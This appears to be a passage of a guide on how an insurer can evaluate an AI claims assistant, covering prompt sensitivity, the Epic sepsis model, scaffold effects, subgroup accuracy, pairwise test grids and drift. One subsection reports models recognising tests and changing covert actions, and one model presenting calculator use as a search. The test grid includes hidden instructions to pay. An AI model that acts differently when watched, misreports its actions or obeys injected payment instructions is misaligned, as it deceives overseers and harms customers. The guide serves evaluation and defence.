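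The raw outputs are worth requesting first because they take up little space, anyone can recalculate the score from them in minutes, and they remain usable after the supplier withdraws the model. The baseline is worth requesting next because if a simple rule table catches 78% of invalid claims and the supplier's model catches 80%, the insurer may not need the model.

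## Checking whether results hold for new inputs and situations

The insurer could use that whole package from the supplier to rerun the test and get exactly the same score, yet the assistant could still do badly on next month's claims. A rerun uses the same inputs under the same conditions, so it doesn't test how the assistant handles new wording, new customers and software that keeps changing.

### New wording and formats

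In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed details of a prompt that don't affect its meaning, such as spacing and punctuation. The accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, varied by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is long out of date, but large swings still appear in newer tests.

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups, which varied the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the method of reading the answer. Gemma 4 31B's score ranged from 31% to 89%. On average, 85% of the questions a model answered correctly in the standard set-up were answered wrongly in at least one other, though this is a harsh standard because a single failure counts. Two models came first in 24 of the 26 set-ups between them, and two others came first once each, by one question and by three.

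Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording that researchers had blamed on the models comes from rigid grading, in which the evaluator ignores the text a model writes and picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. They asked seven models questions in 12 different wordings. With rigid grading, the accuracy of Gemma 2 on a science test had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the wordings. When another AI model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

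The averages may be steadier than earlier studies suggested, but individual answers still change with the wording. When people graded a sample of the answers collected by Hua and colleagues, the answers to all 12 wordings received the same verdict on only 73% of questions, and on 52% in the hardest science test. Gains and losses cancel out in the average, but a customer can still have a valid claim rejected because of how it is worded. The insurer should therefore submit each test claim in several wordings and count how many decisions change.

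### New people, places and times

Models can also score differently on a new test set built the same way as the original. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, although their ranking barely changed. A year later, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in how Recht's team had selected the new pictures, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

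Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its warnings were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

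Results at other hospitals were mixed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the same product was worse than guessing in one setting and good in another.

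Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had relied on billing codes, and that one of the 2021 study's researchers called them imprecise but said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging cases doctors had already suspected.

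The second version of Epic's sepsis model does better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned it on its own patients. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. However, the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

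An insurer that buys a claims assistant is in the same position as these hospitals. It should test the product on its own claims, set its own thresholds, and check that the supplier defines an invalid claim the same way the insurer does.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same score on the insurer's own test may not be equally safe to use. Training data often fits several different rules, and an ordinary test doesn't show which one a model has learned, a problem researchers call underspecification.

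Suppose every genuine invoice in the insurer's past claims has a repair shop's logo and a valid tax number, and every fake one has neither. One model learns to look for the logo and another learns to check the tax number, and both score 94%. Then fraudsters start copying logos, and the first model approves their invoices.

In a 2020 study, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in their random seeds and had nearly equal test scores. The image models differed much more in performance on distorted photographs than on ordinary ones, and models that detect eye disease differed on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data.

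To tell the two models apart, the insurer needs test claims in which the clues conflict, such as an invoice with a logo but a false tax number, rather than more claims of the usual kind. It should include these claims in the tests it repeats after any retraining.

### The software around the model

The scaffold also affects agents' scores on tests other than CORE-Bench. In independent tests on a set of real programming problems, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73% of 15 customer-service tasks with one scaffold and 53% with another. But an identical rerun with the better scaffold gave 87%, so with so few tasks, much of the difference between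 scaffolds could be chance.

Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with unlimited memory and processing power than with strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources helped mainly by preventing crashes. Beyond that, they let the agent solve tasks in ways that need a lot of memory. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set its limits.

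The amount of text an agent is allowed to process has a similar effect. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. It didn't help on a health test, where agents had little way to check their own work. If an insurer tests its assistant with a high limit and then lowers it to save money, the test results may not apply to the version its customers use.

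A benchmark's tasks may be faulty. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents.

More tasks can't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing with too few scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They measure the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, and with unlimited tasks the most it can reach is:

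highest reliability = M ÷ (M + S ÷ n)

Here M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, S is the variance from some models working better with some scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, reliability is at most 0.5 with one scaffold and at most 0.8 with four. In the real data, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. Unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.10 to the reliability of a model ranking.

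The insurer is buying a complete system, so it should compare complete systems. If it later changes the scaffold, it should run the tests again even if the model stays the same.

### When a system can tell it is being tested

A test may also fail to predict how a model behaves in real use because the model recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether conversation transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUC was 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

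It is less certain whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models that found small effects at most. The effect probably depends on the model and on what is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

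OpenAI addresses this by testing with real conversations. Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The new model judged these to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts.

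The forecasts still had large errors. One behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the method was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The method also misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

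The insurer can similarly run a new version on last week's claims with recorded tool replies, as in an incident replay. Doctored invoices for security tests should look like ordinary ones, without file names such as "test_attack_3.pdf".

### A good average can hide a failing group

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 real claims, 940 in German or French and 60 in Polish. It gets 884 of the German and French claims right (94%) but only 36 of the Polish ones (60%). Its overall accuracy still looks fine at 92% because so few of the claims are in Polish.

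Small groups also produce wide intervals. The Wilson interval for accuracy on Polish claims runs from 47% to 71%, which is wide but still clearly below 94%. If the sample had contained only ten Polish claims, six of them right, the interval would have run from 31% to 83%. To measure accuracy to within 5 points either way, the insurer needs about 370 Polish claims, which would take just over two weeks to collect at 24 a day.

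Wong and colleagues checked Epic's second model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major unexplained differences. But this is weak reassurance for small groups. At one hospital system, one racial group had only seven patients with sepsis. If the model caught four of them, the true share of cases it catches in that group could be anywhere from 25% to 84%.

Checking many groups causes the opposite problem, a higher risk of false alarms. If the insurer compares 20 independent groups at the usual 95% confidence level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It should therefore choose the most important groups in advance and use new claims to retest any group with a suspicious result.

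### A test grid for the claims assistant

Random samples of past claims contain few unusual situations and even fewer combinations of them. A test grid creates these on purpose. The insurer first lists the factors that might cause trouble and gives each one a few levels:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | German | French | Polish |
| Document type | PDF invoice | Photo of a paper invoice | Email from a repair shop |
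| Length | 1 page | 5 pages | 30 pages |
| Rarity | Broken windscreen | Flood damage | Damage to a vintage car |
| Missing data | Nothing | Date of the damage | Photographs |
| Tool failure | None | Policy database doesn't respond | Policy database returns an incomplete record |
| Hostile input | None | Visible instruction to pay | Hidden instruction to pay |

Seven factors with three levels each give 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. With 20 different claims for each, the insurer would need 43,740 runs.

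Pairwise testing needs far fewer because it covers every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Seven factors form 21 pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of levels, which makes 189. A single test covers 21 of them at once. As few as 12 tests can cover all 189, but 18 are more useful because they can be arranged so that each pair of levels occurs exactly twice. In the list below, each digit gives the level of one factor, in the order of the table:

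| Tests | Levels |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1111111, 1222222, 1333333, 2112233, 2223311, 2331122 |
| 7 to 12 | 3121323, 3232131, 3313212, 1133221, 1211332, 1322113 |
| 13 to 18 | 2123132, 2231213, 2313231, 3132312, 3213123, 3321231 |

Test 7, for example, is a five-page PDF invoice in Polish for a broken windscreen. The photographs are missing, the policy database doesn't respond, and the file contains a hidden instruction. The insurer must write down the right outcome for each test before running it. For Test 7, the assistant should pass the claim to a handler.

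With 20 claims per test, the grid takes 360 runs. Each level appears in six tests, or 120 runs, so the insurer can compare accuracy with and without a tool failure while the other factors stay balanced. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under a disturbance by normal accuracy. If accuracy falls from 92% to 69% when the database doesn't respond, the result is 0.75. The insurer should also report both accuracies, because a poor system that drops from 30% to 29% would score 0.97.

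The grid also helps the insurer find the causes of failures. Suppose only tests 7 and 17 fail. Both combine Polish, an unresponsive database and a hidden instruction, and no other test contains any two of these three. The insurer can repeat both tests in German. If they still fail, the language isn't the cause.

Some combinations may be impossible, such as a 30-page email if the system rejects long emails. The insurer should replace any test that uses one, then check that the tests still cover every possible pair.

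### What pairwise testing misses

The seven factors have 945 possible combinations of three levels. Eighteen tests can cover at most 630 of them, so at least a third remain untested. For instance, no test combines a hidden instruction and missing photographs with a normally working database, although a fraudster might well create that situation. Covering every combination of three levels takes roughly 40 to 50 tests, which the insurer can easily run.

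Evidence from conventional software supports limiting tests to combinations of a few inputs. Testing combinations of two to four inputs can find more than 90% of failures, according to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018). *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites a NIST finding that no failure needed more than four to six factors to trigger it, but it also cites researchers who considered testing pairs alone insufficient for critical software.

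These figures may not apply to AI. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, the method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors, but a language model may respond to details nobody thought to list. A fault in conventional software also usually appears every time its conditions occur, whereas an AI assistant may fail only occasionally under the same conditions, so 20 runs can miss the failure.

A system can also fail on values between the ones tested. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers have to divide continuous quantities into a few fixed values. An assistant tested on files of 5 and 30 pages might handle both but lose the last page of a 12-page file.

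Finally, the grid can't estimate everyday accuracy, because two-thirds of its tests contain a hostile instruction. The insurer needs the random sample for that.

### Can broad testing show that a system is reliable in general?

Some evaluators hope that enough varied tests can establish that a system is reliable, full stop. Others accept only claims about the conditions tested.

Results from broad tests carry over to new situations better than results from narrow ones. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Random sampling also allows conclusions about untested situations. If an insurer picks 50 situations at random from a long list and the assistant handles all of them, the insurer can be 95% confident that the assistant fails in no more than about 6% of the situations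 on the list.

That argument depends on the list, and nobody can list everything that will happen next year. Hardy and colleagues themselves warn that good results on similar new tasks don't show that a benchmark represents all real uses. Williams and colleagues limit their forecasts to the kind of traffic they sampled. In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues state the narrow view in the title of a 2023 paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The sepsis results support this view, since a model that did well at one hospital did badly at another.

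The narrow view is the safer basis for decisions about money or health. Broad scores are useful for choosing which three or four products to test properly. An insurer may have good reasons to expect, for example, that a result for Austrian invoices will also hold for German ones, but it should state those reasons and check a sample.

### State the conditions

A claim about the assistant's accuracy should name the conditions under which it holds. An illustrative version might read:

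> In September and October 2026, version 4.2 of the claims assistant correctly decided 92% of 1,000 randomly selected claims (95% interval: 90% to 94%). All were car or home claims of up to €1,000, with documents of up to 30 pages. Accuracy was 94% for claims in German and French and 60% for claims in Polish, so Polish claims go to a handler. We have not tested other languages or claims involving injuries. This statement expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools or budget change.

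The software should enforce these limits. If someone submits a claim in Spanish, the assistant should pass it to a handler automatically, since busy staff won't remember what the statement covers.

Thapa and colleagues add conditions that matter in an emergency, such as incomplete information and time pressure. If the insurer plans to rely on the assistant after a major storm, it should test the assistant with as many claims as such a storm would bring.

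### Watch for drift after release

Drift is a gradual change that makes old test results less accurate. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. If Polish claims rise from 6% to 20% of the total, and the assistant handles them itself, its overall accuracy falls from 92% to about 87%, even though its accuracy in each language stays the same. In other cases the right answer changes. After a rise in repair prices, an invoice that once looked inflated may be normal.

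The insurer can count languages, document types, missing photographs and tool errors every day without knowing the right decisions. Changes in these counts give an early warning but don't show whether accuracy has fallen.

To detect a rise in the error rate, handlers have to recheck a random sample of decisions. Suppose they check 200 decisions a week and the normal error rate is 8%, or 16 errors. An alarm set at 26 errors would go off by chance in about 1% of weeks, or about once every two years. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in the first week about nine times out of ten. A rise to 12% would typically take two or three weeks to detect.

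As in the original test, handlers shouldn't see the assistant's answer before they decide. Wong and colleagues warn of a similar problem in hospitals. An alert may prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The insurer should also compare each week's results with those at release. If it compares them only with the previous week's, accuracy can fall by half a point a week for months without setting off an alarm.

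When the alarm goes off, staff should first check whether the supplier has changed the model, then look at the errors by group. If most of the errors come from one kind of claim, the insurer can send those claims to handlers while it investigates and keep using the assistant for the rest.
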